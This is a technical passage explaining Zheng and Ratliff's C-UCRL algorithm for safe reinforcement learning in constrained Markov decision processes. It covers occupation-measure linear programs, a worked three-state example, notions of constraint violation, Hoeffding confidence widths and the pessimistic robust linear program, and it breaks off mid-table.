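# Safe reinforcement learning with known transitions: confidence intervals and robust linear programs

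## The problem: a known map, unknown rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents (programs or machines that make decisions in sequence) learn by trial what their actions are worth. These trials can do harm. For example, a vehicle learning to drive this way may hit something, and a recommender system may show people things that offend them. The safe exploration problem is the task of keeping such harm within bounds during learning, not just afterward.

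In one version of the problem, the agent knows exactly how its actions move it from one situation to the next, and only has to learn what each action earns and what it costs. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning with Known Dynamics*, proposed an algorithm for this version called C-UCRL. It puts a confidence interval around every unknown reward and cost, assumes the high end of each, and chooses the agent's behaviour by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Their theorems state that, with a probability the user sets in advance, every policy the agent runs has a long-run average cost within a given limit, and the reward the agent forgoes over T steps grows roughly as T^(3/4).

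The motivating example is a robot in unfamiliar terrain. It knows how it moves but can learn which places are hazardous only by going there. In the extended version of the paper, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot is a Mars rover and the hazards are steep slopes.

### States, policies and the cost limit

The standard model for such a robot is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of S states (here, the places where the robot can be), a finite set of A actions (the moves it can try), a reward for each action in each state, and a table of transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s' next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

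Knowing the transitions means knowing the probability of each possible outcome of a move, though the outcome itself can still be random. In one of Zheng and Ratliff's simulations, a robot that heads north has a small, known chance of ending up to the east.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The relevant policies are stationary, meaning that these probabilities stay the same at every visit to the state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

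After each step the robot observes a reward r and a cost c, both between 0 and 1. The model judges a policy by its long-run averages:

J(π) = lim E[ (1/T) Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

C(π) = lim E[ (1/T) Σₜ c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The sums run over the first T steps, E is the expected value, and T goes to infinity. J(π) is the average reward and C(π) is the average cost. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) argued that such averages suit systems like communication networks, which perform so many operations in so short a time that discounting the later ones would hardly matter.

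The robot must maximize J(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. If the cost is 1 in a hazardous place and 0 everywhere else, C(π) is the share of time the robot spends in hazardous places, so d = 0.2 means it can spend at most one step in five there. There can be several costs c₁, …, cₘ, each with its own limit dᵢ. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

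### What the agent knows and what it has to learn

Before its first step, the agent knows the states, the actions, the whole table P, and the limits. It also knows that every reward and cost lies between 0 and 1. It has a baseline policy that is already known to respect the limits and that it can run while it has no data.

Zheng and Ratliff motivate the problem with a robot whose dynamics are known with some uncertainty, but they assume in their analysis that P is exact. Any error in P would carry over into the average costs that the agent computes.

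The agent has to learn the mean reward r̄(s,a) and the mean cost c̄(s,a) of every state-action pair. With m cost limits, S states and A actions, it must estimate (m+1)·S·A means. Each visit to a pair gives independent, noisy draws of its reward and costs, which Zheng and Ratliff take from a binomial distribution in their simulations. With a single trial per draw, a pair with a mean cost of 0.6 produces a cost of 1 on about 60% of visits and 0 on the rest, so one visit is weak evidence of the mean.

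The agent doesn't know the mean reward or cost even of actions that a human would assume are safe. Staying put may be safe and incur no cost, but the agent can only learn this by staying put many times. Because the baseline policy respects the limit, the agent knows that one particular weighted average of the unknown costs is below d. It can't infer anything from this about the cost of a single action in a single state, unless the limit is so tight that hardly any cost is possible.

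### The linear program for known means

Suppose the agent knows all the mean rewards and costs. It can then compute the best policy without further learning. C-UCRL repeatedly solves nearly the same problem, with cautious estimates in place of the means, so the calculation is worth going through in full.

The average reward is an awkward function of the action probabilities, because a change in what the robot does in one place changes how often it reaches all the others. The way round this is to choose shares of time instead. For a given policy, let y(s,a) be the long-run share of steps on which the robot is in state s and takes action a:

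y(s,a) = lim E[ (1/T) Σₜ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. The table of all these shares is the policy's occupation measure. Given y, the average reward is just the mean rewards weighted by time, Σ r̄(s,a) y(s,a), and the average cost has the same form. Both are linear in y. The search for the best policy therefore becomes a linear program:

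| Line | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | maximise Σ r̄(s,a) y(s,a) over all pairs (s,a) |
| Flow balance | Σ y(s',a') over all a' = Σ P(s'\|s,a) y(s,a) over all (s,a), for every state s' |
| Total | Σ y(s,a) = 1 |
| Nonnegativity | y(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair |
| Cost limit | Σ c̄ᵢ(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ dᵢ for every i |

Flow balance is the line that contains the map. Its left side is the share of time the robot spends in s'. Its right side is the share of steps that end in s', summed over every place the robot could have come from. In the long run the two must be equal, because the robot cannot be in s' more often than it arrives there (a step spent staying put counts as an arrival). Without this line, the program would assign all of the robot's time to the highest-reward move, even if the robot had to travel back before repeating it.

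The total and nonnegativity conditions simply make the y(s,a) a probability distribution. Only the cost limit distinguishes a CMDP from an ordinary Markov decision process, and it adds one constraint for each kind of cost.

Once a solver has returned the best y, the policy follows by division:

π(a|s) = y(s,a) / Σ y(s,a') over all a'

The probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent in the state. If the solution assigns no time to a state, the formula gives 0/0 and the designer has to choose an action there, preferably one that leads back to the states the solution uses.

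### The three-state example

Zheng and Ratliff illustrate C-UCRL on a CMDP small enough to solve by hand, with three states and two actions. "Navigate" moves the agent around a ring, from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. "Stay" leaves it where it is. Staying has a mean reward and a mean cost of zero. The three navigating moves have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 and mean costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The cost limit is d = 0.2. A learner would have to estimate twelve means, one reward and one cost for each of the six state-action pairs.

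Assume that navigation always succeeds. Flow balance for state 1 then reads

y(1,stay) + y(1,navigate) = y(1,stay) + y(3,navigate)

and the staying terms cancel. The robot must leave state 1 as often as it enters it from state 3. The same holds for the other two states, so all three moves take up the same share of time, f. This also means that it makes no difference in which order the three rewards and costs sit on the ring.

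The average reward is (0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0) f = 1.8 f and the average cost is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6) f = 0.9 f. Without the cost limit, the agent would never stay, so f would be 1/3. The average reward would then be 0.6 and the average cost 0.3, which is above the limit of 0.2. Meeting the limit requires 0.9 f ≤ 0.2, so f ≤ 2/9. Since reward rises with f, the best choice is f = 2/9, which gives an average reward of 0.4 and an average cost of 0.2. The agent then spends two thirds of its time moving and one third standing still.

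Under Zheng and Ratliff's baseline policy, the agent navigates with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.8 in every state. It then spends a third of its time in each state, so f = 0.2/3 = 1/15, the average reward is 0.12 and the average cost is 0.06. This cost is well below the limit, but the reward is less than a third of what the limit permits.

| Policy | Share of time per move, f | Average reward | Average cost |
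|---|---|---|---|
| Always navigate | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Best within the limit | 2/9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Baseline | 1/15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program fixes the total fraction of time the agent should spend staying, but not how that time is divided among the states. In one solution, the agent spends 1/9 of its time staying in each state, so it navigates with probability (2/9)/(1/3) = 2/3 everywhere. In another, it stays only in state 1, where it navigates with probability (2/9)/(5/9) = 2/5, and it always navigates in states 2 and 3. Both policies earn 0.4. The optimal policy that Zheng and Ratliff plot has some probability of staying in each state, like the first solution.

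The second solution also shows why shares of time are easier to work with than action probabilities. Suppose the agent navigates with probability p in state 1 and always in the other two. A full lap takes 1/p + 2 steps on average and earns 1.8, so the average reward is 1.8p/(1 + 2p), which is not linear in p. The average cost isn't linear in p either, so cutting p from 1 to 1/2 lowers it by only a quarter, from 0.3 to 0.225, which is still too high. Both averages are linear in the shares of time f.

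The program's first three restrictions allow every table y that balances, but some of these tables do not belong to any stationary policy. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* with a proof that every balanced table belongs to some policy if the process is unichain, meaning that every deterministic policy leads the agent into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The three-state example is not unichain, because an agent that always stays can be stuck in any of the three states. In this example, a table that gives half of the time to staying in state 1 and half to staying in state 2, with no movement at all, balances. An agent that starts in state 1 cannot produce it, because the agent either never leaves state 1 or eventually leaves and never comes back.

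This matters little, because Yu and colleagues prove that in a wider class of processes, which includes the example, only some points on the boundary of the set of balanced tables are missing, and the program's optimal value is still the best that stationary policies can achieve. This can be checked directly in the example, where the policy obtained by division keeps visiting all three states and reproduces y exactly whenever f is above zero.

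### Why the best policy usually randomises

A Markov decision process without a cost limit always has a deterministic policy that does as well as any other. With a limit, every deterministic policy may do worse than a randomised one, as in the three-state example. It has eight deterministic policies. One navigates in every state, and its average cost of 0.3 is over the limit. The other seven stay in at least one state, so the agent reaches such a state within two steps and remains there, with no reward and no cost. The best deterministic policy within the limit therefore earns nothing, whereas a randomised one earns 0.4.

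Beutler and Ross explain the general pattern by dropping the limit and instead subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For every λ, some deterministic policy is then optimal. As λ rises, the average cost of the optimal policy falls. When there are only finitely many deterministic policies, it falls in jumps, and the limit d usually lies inside a jump, between the average costs of two deterministic policies. Choosing between these two at random at every step, with the right probability, brings the average cost to d. Beutler and Ross prove that with one limit the best policy is either deterministic or a mixture of this kind, provided that some particular state is reachable from everywhere under every deterministic policy. The example violates that condition but still follows the pattern, because navigating with probability 2/3 everywhere means choosing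 at random between "always navigate" and "always stay" at each step.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, in unichain processes with K average-cost limits, an optimal policy never has to randomise in more than K states. The example has one limit, and the solution above that stays only in state 1 randomises only in that state. The same paper shows that for a single limit a fixed schedule can replace randomising. In the example, the agent could navigate twice, stay once, and repeat. It would use each of the three moves for 2/9 of the time, but it would have to keep count, so the policy would no longer be stationary.

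The effect also occurs even with a single state, where the CMDP becomes a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Zheng and Ratliff simulate a bandit with two arms, where the arm with the higher reward has a mean cost above the limit. The best policy pulls that arm with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25.

A constraint can be active even when a CMDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Zheng and Ratliff are therefore not quite right when they say, in a remark on randomised policies, that such a CMDP is trivial to solve because its constraints are not active. In the three-state example, setting d = 0 forces f = 0, so "always stay" is optimal within the limit. That policy is deterministic, but the constraint is active, because without it the average reward would rise from 0 to 0.6.

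A slightly weaker claim holds: if a deterministic policy is optimal and its average cost is strictly below d, the limit is irrelevant. If some y that ignores the limit earned more reward, the agent could shift a little of its time towards y, gain reward and still stay below d, so the policy would not have been optimal. Exceptions can occur only when d exactly equals the average cost of a deterministic policy, and there are finitely many such values (0 and 0.3 in the example). The remark is therefore true for nearly every d, and neither of the main theorems relies on it. I would still drop the word "trivial", because an agent that does not know the costs cannot tell beforehand whether the limit matters.

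### Where the method comes from

C-UCRL combines two older lines of work. Its linear program comes from operations research, and Zheng and Ratliff take it from Altman's book. An earlier paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for linear conditions on long-run state-action frequencies without assuming a single recurrent class. In this operations research work, the rewards and costs are known from the start.

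The learning comes from UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). A UCRL2 agent has no cost limit, but it is given neither the rewards nor the transitions. At the start of each episode, it picks the Markov decision process with the highest achievable average reward among all those that are plausible given its data, and it follows a nearly optimal policy for that process until the next episode. This is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The agent collects high rewards if its optimistic guess is right, and otherwise collects data that correct the guess. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost over T steps against the best policy is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)), where the diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two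 states that are hardest to connect.

An agent that was optimistic about costs would discover its mistake by exceeding the limit. Zheng and Ratliff therefore stay optimistic about rewards but are pessimistic about costs, which turns the program above into what they call a robust linear program. They also measure lost reward against the best randomised policy, whereas the benchmark for UCRL2 is a deterministic policy. Unlike UCRL2, their method does not learn the transitions, an extension they leave to future work.

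## What "safe while learning" does and does not promise

Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policies πₜ that it runs satisfy

Cᵢ(πₜ) ≤ dᵢ for every limit i and every time step t.

C-UCRL's guarantee has exactly this form, and it limits a long-run average. In the three-state example, the best policy meets the limit d = 0.2 even though one of its moves has a mean cost of 0.6. The limit also applies to each policy separately, including policies that the agent runs only to gather data, so a month of low costs doesn't allow the agent to run a policy that exceeds the limit later.

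A δ-safe algorithm with δ = 0.1 has at least a 90% chance of never running a policy that exceeds the limit, however many policies it runs. This is a stronger guarantee than a 90% chance for each policy separately. If an algorithm ran 100 policies, each with an independent 90% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all 100 would stay within it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

With the remaining probability δ, the data may be misleading and can make a high-cost action look low-cost for a while. In that case, the definition does not bound how far the average cost exceeds the limit, or for how long.

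### Totals that offset violations and totals that don't

Much of the theory of learning in CMDPs is episodic. The agent runs one policy per episode, and the theorems bound its total violation over K episodes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, define two such totals. For a single cost limit they amount to:

soft violation = [ Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ]₊

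hard violation = Σₖ [ C(πₖ) − d ]₊

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. An episode below the limit offsets one above it in the soft total but counts as zero in the hard total.

In the three-state example, the agent could alternate between two policies, following each long enough for its long-run average to apply. The first always navigates and has an average cost of 0.3. The second navigates with probability 1/3 in every state, so each move takes up 1/9 of the time and the average cost is 0.1. With d = 0.2, the first policy is 0.1 above the limit and the second is 0.1 below it.

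| Episodes | Soft violation | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

The two policies earn 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.4, which is the same as the best policy within the limit. This agent has no fault when judged by total reward and soft violation, even though it exceeds the limit in half of all episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) warn of this case in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, noting that driving very safely in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

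Many real algorithms behave like this. They use a Lagrange multiplier, which they raise after an episode exceeds the limit and lower after an episode stays under it. The policy then oscillates around the best one, and only the average over many policies converges. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, bounded the hard total for algorithms based on linear programming, but only the soft total for those based on multipliers. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to these oscillations.

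Some algorithms prevent this offsetting. Müller and colleagues add terms to the objective that favour randomised policies and discourage large multipliers. This damps the swings, and they prove that the hard total then grows more slowly than K. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the multiplier to accumulate only positive estimated violations, so cautious episodes no longer offset violations in others.

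Total hard violation can grow slowly even when many episodes violate the constraint. If the total after K episodes is √K, it is 100 after 10,000 episodes, which could mean that 1,000 episodes each exceeded the limit by 0.1. δ-safety is stricter, because it requires every episode to satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. Hard violation is a sum of nonnegative terms and is zero only if every term is zero, so an algorithm is δ-safe exactly when its total hard violation is zero with at least that probability. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, list C-UCRL among algorithms that only bound the amount of violation, but its guarantee is stronger than that.

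Some episodic algorithms have a similar guarantee, and they too rely on a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) restricts the agent to a pessimistically chosen set of policies. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the safe policy so much weight in the first episode that the limit would hold even if everything else the agent did had the maximum cost. With the baseline cost of 0.06 from the three-state example, a maximum of 1 and a limit of 0.2, that weight would be about 85%.

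Total violation also depends on which policies it includes. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policies their algorithm returns from those it executes while exploring. Their bound on soft violation is of order √K for the returned policies, but K^(3/4) when it includes exploratory actions.

### A limit on every step, and a limit on one run

A step-wise limit requires c̄(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ d at every step t. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) measures violations by summing [c̄(sₜ,aₜ) − d]₊ over all steps, so a step below the limit cannot offset one above it.

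With d = 0.2 in the three-state example, this limit permits the moves that cost 0.2 and 0.1 but not the one that costs 0.6. The agent can move at most twice before it has to stop in front of the high-cost move, and it earns nothing after that. The policy that earns 0.4 takes the high-cost move on 2/9 of its steps and exceeds the step-wise limit by 0.4 each time, or about 89 per 1,000 steps in total. A δ-safe algorithm's total step-wise violation can therefore grow in proportion to time. However, an algorithm that never exceeds the step-wise limit also meets the average limit, because if no step has a mean cost above d, the average can't be above d.

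Even this limit concerns mean costs, so a permitted action can still produce a cost of 1 on some visits.

A limit on the costs that the agent actually incurs is a further requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a version of it among seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Without their discounting of later costs, it reads

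P( Σₜ cₜ ≤ B ) = 1,

where cₜ is the cost observed at step t and B is the budget for the whole run.

Suppose an agent has a single action, which costs 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Its average cost is 0.2, so it meets the limit d = 0.2. Over ten steps the budget is 2, and the agent exceeds it in about 32% of runs. Over 1,000 steps it exceeds the budget of 200 in nearly half of all runs, although it exceeds 250 in fewer than one run in 10,000. The long-run average does not show these fluctuations. To keep to a budget with certainty, an agent has to track its accumulated cost and have a zero-cost action available, such as staying put in the three-state example. Its policy then depends on its history as well as its current state.

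### After each change of policy

C(π) describes a policy's costs once its state frequencies have settled. The policy's mixing time closely approximates the number of steps this takes. In episode k, C-UCRL runs the baseline policy for h steps and then the policy from its linear program for (k − 1)h steps. The agent is not reset to a fixed starting state between policies, so each policy starts in the state where the last one ended, and its costs can exceed the limit for a while.

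In the three-state example, suppose that the moves out of states 1, 2 and 3 cost 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and that the agent is in state 3 when it switches to navigating with probability 2/3 everywhere. Its expected cost is 0.40 on the first step, 0.22 on the second and 0.13 on the third. The total is about 0.76, but a limit of 0.2 per step allows only 0.6 over three steps. In the long run, the total expected excess settles at 1/6 of a unit. If the agent starts in state 1 instead, its total expected cost ends up slightly below the limit.

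Such excesses matter less as learning goes on, because C-UCRL changes policy only twice per episode and the episodes get longer. K episodes take hK(K + 1)/2 steps. In the example, each change of policy adds at most 0.8 to the expected total cost. With h = 100 and K = 50, the 100 changes therefore add at most 80 units over 127,500 steps, or about 0.0006 per step. The added cost could be much larger in an environment where some policies take very long to settle.

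Harm that happens only once is a more serious problem. If a rover tips over, incurs a cost of 1, and then lies still at no further cost, its long-run average cost is zero, which satisfies any limit. A designer who wants to prevent such accidents must either assign a cost to every step after the accident as well or use another kind of limit.

The episodic setting of Efroni and colleagues avoids the transient problem. Every episode starts in the same state and lasts H steps, and the limit applies to the expected total over all H steps, including the early ones. However, something has to return the agent to the starting state before each episode, and a rover on Mars has nothing that can do this.

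### Where the agent starts

The linear program includes the known transitions and the estimated means, but not the agent's current state. If a policy can settle in separate groups of states, the program can return time shares that the agent can't achieve from its current state.

The table that puts all the time on "stay" in state 1 satisfies flow balance and has no cost. Suppose the agent is in state 3, where the table assigns no time and the policy formula is therefore undefined. If the software fills the gap with "navigate", the agent reaches state 1 in one step and stays there, as the table specifies. If it fills the gap with "stay", the agent remains in state 3 forever. This is harmless in the original example, where staying has no cost. But if staying in state 3 had a mean cost of 1, the agent's average cost would be 1, although the program had computed 0 for the policy. Such tables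 are most likely early on, when the agent has visited only one state-action pair often enough for its cost to look low.

A sensible default doesn't solve every case. Change the example so that staying in state 2 has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while moving or staying elsewhere has no reward or cost. With d = 0.2, one optimal table assigns 80% of the time to staying in state 1 and 20% to staying in state 2. The program computes an average cost of 0.2, but the resulting policy never moves between the two states. Its average cost is 0 if the agent starts in state 1 and 1 if it starts in state 2. The average is 0.2 only across a group of agents in which 80% start in state 1 and 20% in state 2.

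The missing assumption is the unichain condition, extended to randomised policies. It requires every stationary policy to have a single recurrent class, the group of states that it keeps revisiting. The long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state then doesn't depend on where the agent starts. The condition also makes the undefined entries harmless in the long run. By flow balance, once the agent enters the set of states to which the table assigns time, it never leaves. That set therefore contains the single recurrent class, so the agent ends up there whatever it does in the other states, though it still incurs transient costs on the way.

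Zheng and Ratliff assume something like this only for the baseline policy, under which the agent can get from every state to every other. They assume nothing similar about the policies that the linear program produces, and the three-state example violates the unichain condition. Yet in their safety proof, they equate the average cost of each such policy with the cost computed from its table. Efroni and colleagues describe C-UCRL as requiring an ergodic process, which is closer to what the proof requires. The theorem should therefore include the stronger assumption, or the algorithm should check each policy before running it. The agent can do this check because it knows the transitions and can compute the recurrent classes. It could also require a small positive share of time for every state-action pair, which would connect all the states in the example but would reduce the reward somewhat.

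The assumption is also hard to satisfy in some of the settings where safety matters most. Wachi and colleagues point out that after a catastrophic action, an agent often can't get back to its earlier state by itself.

### Which notion suits which use

Soft violation suits budgets for energy, money or network capacity, where using less today makes up for using more yesterday. Zhou and colleagues recommend this measure for budget-style and long-run average limits. A bound on hard violation suits cases where some violations during learning are tolerable but later caution doesn't undo them.

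δ-safety is appropriate when the frequency of a hazard matters and any of the policies might stay in use for a long time. An example is a rover whose wheels wear down on rough ground. A limit on a single run is the right choice when there is only one run to consider, as with one patient or one battery.

A limit on average cost must be extremely tight to be useful against events such as a crash or a power blackout. Wachi and colleagues cite an inequality showing that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is no more than the expected number of unsafe steps. To use this inequality to guarantee a chance of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, the average cost must be at most 0.00001. C-UCRL would need billions of visits to a state-action pair before its confidence interval was that narrow. A step-wise limit expresses the requirement directly, but learning under one requires other knowledge.

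Amani and colleagues guarantee with high probability that no action's cost exceeds the limit. Their guarantee requires a known safe action in every state, with a cost strictly below the limit. If the agent doesn't know the margin between that cost and the limit, it must first learn it by repeating the action. For a margin of 0.2 and a million episodes, their formula gives between about 5,500 and 22,000 repetitions for each state and step of the episode.

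In some environments, a harmless action can lead to a state where every available action is unsafe. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) handle this case in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, but their agent needs a list of the states that can follow each action, though not their probabilities. The agent could enter a dangerous state if the list omitted a possible state, and it might never try the best action if the list included an impossible one. An agent with known transitions already has this list.

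Shi and colleagues also need a safe set of states and actions to start from, with known costs. C-UCRL's baseline policy doesn't provide one, because a policy can have a low average cost and still take unsafe steps. In the three-state example, the baseline takes the move with cost 0.6 on one step in 15.

Zuo and colleagues assume much less: a safe policy must exist from the starting state, but the agent doesn't have to know that policy or the transitions. In exchange, they allow violations during learning and prove that the total step-wise excess grows roughly as √K. C-UCRL uses the high end of each cost interval, but their algorithm uses the low end, so it keeps trying an action until the data rule it out.

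The time needed to rule out an unsafe action depends mainly on the inverse square of the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.2, this inverse square is about 6 for an action with a cost of 0.6 and 400 for one with a cost of 0.25. An action may have a low cost itself but lead one time in a hundred to a state with no safe way to continue. Ruling out that action is a hundred times as hard as recognising that the state is unsafe.

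## Confidence intervals and the robust linear program

A δ-safe agent has to establish that a policy's average cost is within the limit before running it. The agent has only noisy observations of the costs, so it can never be certain. C-UCRL computes an upper bound for every mean cost so that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It then accepts only policies that would meet the limit even if every mean cost equalled its upper bound.

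### How wide the intervals must be

Suppose the agent visits one state-action pair n times, with n fixed in advance, and averages the costs it observes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is far from the true mean. For independent draws between 0 and 1,

P( |ĉ − c̄| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where ĉ is the average and c̄ the true mean. If the agent can accept a failure probability p, it can set the right side equal to p and solve for ε, which gives ε = √( log(2/p) / (2n) ), with a natural logarithm. For p = 0.1 and n = 100, ε is about 0.12.

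C-UCRL needs many such intervals to hold together. The chance that at least one of several intervals fails is at most the sum of their separate failure chances. This rule is called the union bound, and it lets the agent divide δ among the intervals. Zheng and Ratliff give each interval a failure probability of

p = 6δ / ( SA(m+1) π² t³ )

where t is the time step and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. Putting this p into the formula for ε gives the confidence width, the half-length of the interval:

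w(s,a) = √( log( SA(m+1)π²t³ / (3δ) ) / (2N(s,a)) )

Here N(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair so far.

To check that the shares add up to δ, start with one pair and one quantity (its reward or one of its costs) at time t. The number of visits could be anything from 1 to t, so there are t possible intervals, and their failure probabilities sum to 6δ/(SA(m+1)π²t²). There are SA pairs with m + 1 quantities each, which brings the sum to 6δ/(π²t²). Finally, 1/t² summed over all time steps is π²/6, so the total is δ. (One line of the proof in the extended paper prints t³ where it should have t², but the next line is right.)

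The logarithm splits into four terms. For the three-state example with δ = 0.1 and t = 10,000, they are:

| Factor | What it covers | Its logarithm | Visits it adds for a width of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/δ | One interval, with errors in both directions | 3.0 | 37 |
| SA(m+1) = 12 | Six pairs, each with one reward and one cost | 2.5 | 31 |
| t | Every possible visit count | 9.2 | 115 |
| π²t²/6 | Every time step | 18.9 | 236 |
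| All four | | 33.6 | 420 |

A width of 0.2 therefore takes about 420 visits to a pair. A quarter of that width, 0.05, takes sixteen times as many visits, about 6,700. At a width of 0.2, raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 29 visits per pair. Doubling the number of states adds about nine visits per pair, although there are then twice as many pairs to visit.

The factor for visit counts is needed because the agent doesn't fix n in advance. Its past observations affect where it goes next, which can bias an average. Suppose a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent stops after one draw if it sees a 0 and takes a second draw if it sees a 1. Its final average is 0 half of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected value of that average is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5.

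The usual way to handle this is to imagine a stack of costs for each pair, drawn in advance, from which the agent takes the top one at each visit. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) uses this construction and credits Lattimore and Szepesvári with its name, the "stack of rewards". The average of the first n costs in the stack obeys Hoeffding's inequality for every fixed n. If the intervals hold for all n from 1 to t, then the interval for the count the agent ends up with also holds, however the agent reached that count.

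More than half of the 420 visits are unnecessary. They come from covering every time step separately. An average changes only when the agent visits the pair, so an interval that holds for every visit count also holds at every time step. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* makes the failure probability proportional to 1/n² and sums over all n. Doing the same in C-UCRL would replace t³ in the width with N². A width of 0.2 would then take about 208 visits instead of 420, and a width of 0.05 about 4,570 instead of 6,700, with the same guarantee.

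Even so, C-UCRL's intervals are narrower than those of UCRL2, the algorithm it is based on. The reward width in UCRL2 is √( 7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2N) ), which takes about 1,225 visits to fall to 0.2 in the same setting. UCRL2's intervals are wider because the regret proof by Jaksch and colleagues needs a failure probability that falls as fast as 1/t⁶.

Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't account for how much the observed costs vary. Staying put in the example always costs 0, but after 420 visits its interval is as wide as that of an action that costs 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Empirical Bernstein intervals use the observed variance. With a common version, the interval for staying would reach a width of 0.05 after about 1,600 visits. But the move with a mean cost of 0.6 has a high variance and would need about 9,500 visits, more than with Hoeffding's inequality. *Improved Analysis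 of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) uses such intervals in UCRL2 and replaces the factor D·S in the regret bound with √(D·Γ·S), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow an action. That gain comes from better estimates of the transitions, so an agent that already knows the transitions wouldn't get it.

### One substitution for infinitely many limits

Given its intervals, the agent wants a table of time shares y that meets the limit for every combination of costs the intervals allow:

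Σ c(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d for every c with |c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)| ≤ w(s,a) and c(s,a) ≤ 1

The allowed combinations form a box with one dimension per state-action pair. Each of the box's infinitely many points adds a constraint, so no solver could process the constraints one by one.

One of them implies all the others. Define the pessimistic cost as

c̃(s,a) = min( ĉ(s,a) + w(s,a), 1 )

which is the upper corner of the box. The shares y(s,a) are never negative, so raising any cost either raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. The sum is therefore largest at the upper corner, and if the limit holds there, it holds everywhere in the box. The corner is itself a point of the box, so requiring Σ c̃(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d is no stricter than the whole list. If y could be negative, the worst corner would depend on the signs in y, and the agent couldn't find it before solving the program.

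This argument belongs to robust optimisation. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes the field's aim as finding a solution that is feasible for every value of the uncertain parameters in a given set. *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model* (2026) traces worst-case constraints back at least to a paper by Soyster, who showed how to turn a linear program with inexact constraints into an exact one. *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) shows a similar result for route planning, where the robust problem is a linear program with each road's worst cost as its coefficient if each road's cost lies in its own interval.

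A box is a cautious choice of set because it allows all the costs to be at their upper ends together, even though estimation errors in different pairs are unlikely to all go the same way. *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model* mentions two alternatives. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners of the box but requires a conic quadratic program. The other approach limits how many coefficients can move within their intervals.

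Bertsimas and colleagues tried several uncertainty sets on a portfolio of ten assets. The set that limits total deviation gave rather conservative portfolios when returns followed the historical pattern, but those portfolios were the least affected by random errors of 1 or 2% in the returns. Either alternative might let C-UCRL collect more reward, but would require a new proof that the smaller set contains the true costs with probability 1 − δ.

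### Why the rewards get the opposite treatment

A fully robust program would also take the worst case for the rewards and maximise the lowest reward that the intervals allow. C-UCRL takes the highest:

r̃(s,a) = min( r̂(s,a) + w(s,a), 1 )

where r̂ is the average observed reward. The robust linear program is then

| Line | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | maximise Σ r̃(s,a) y(s,a) |
| Flow balance, total, nonnegativity | as in the program for known means |
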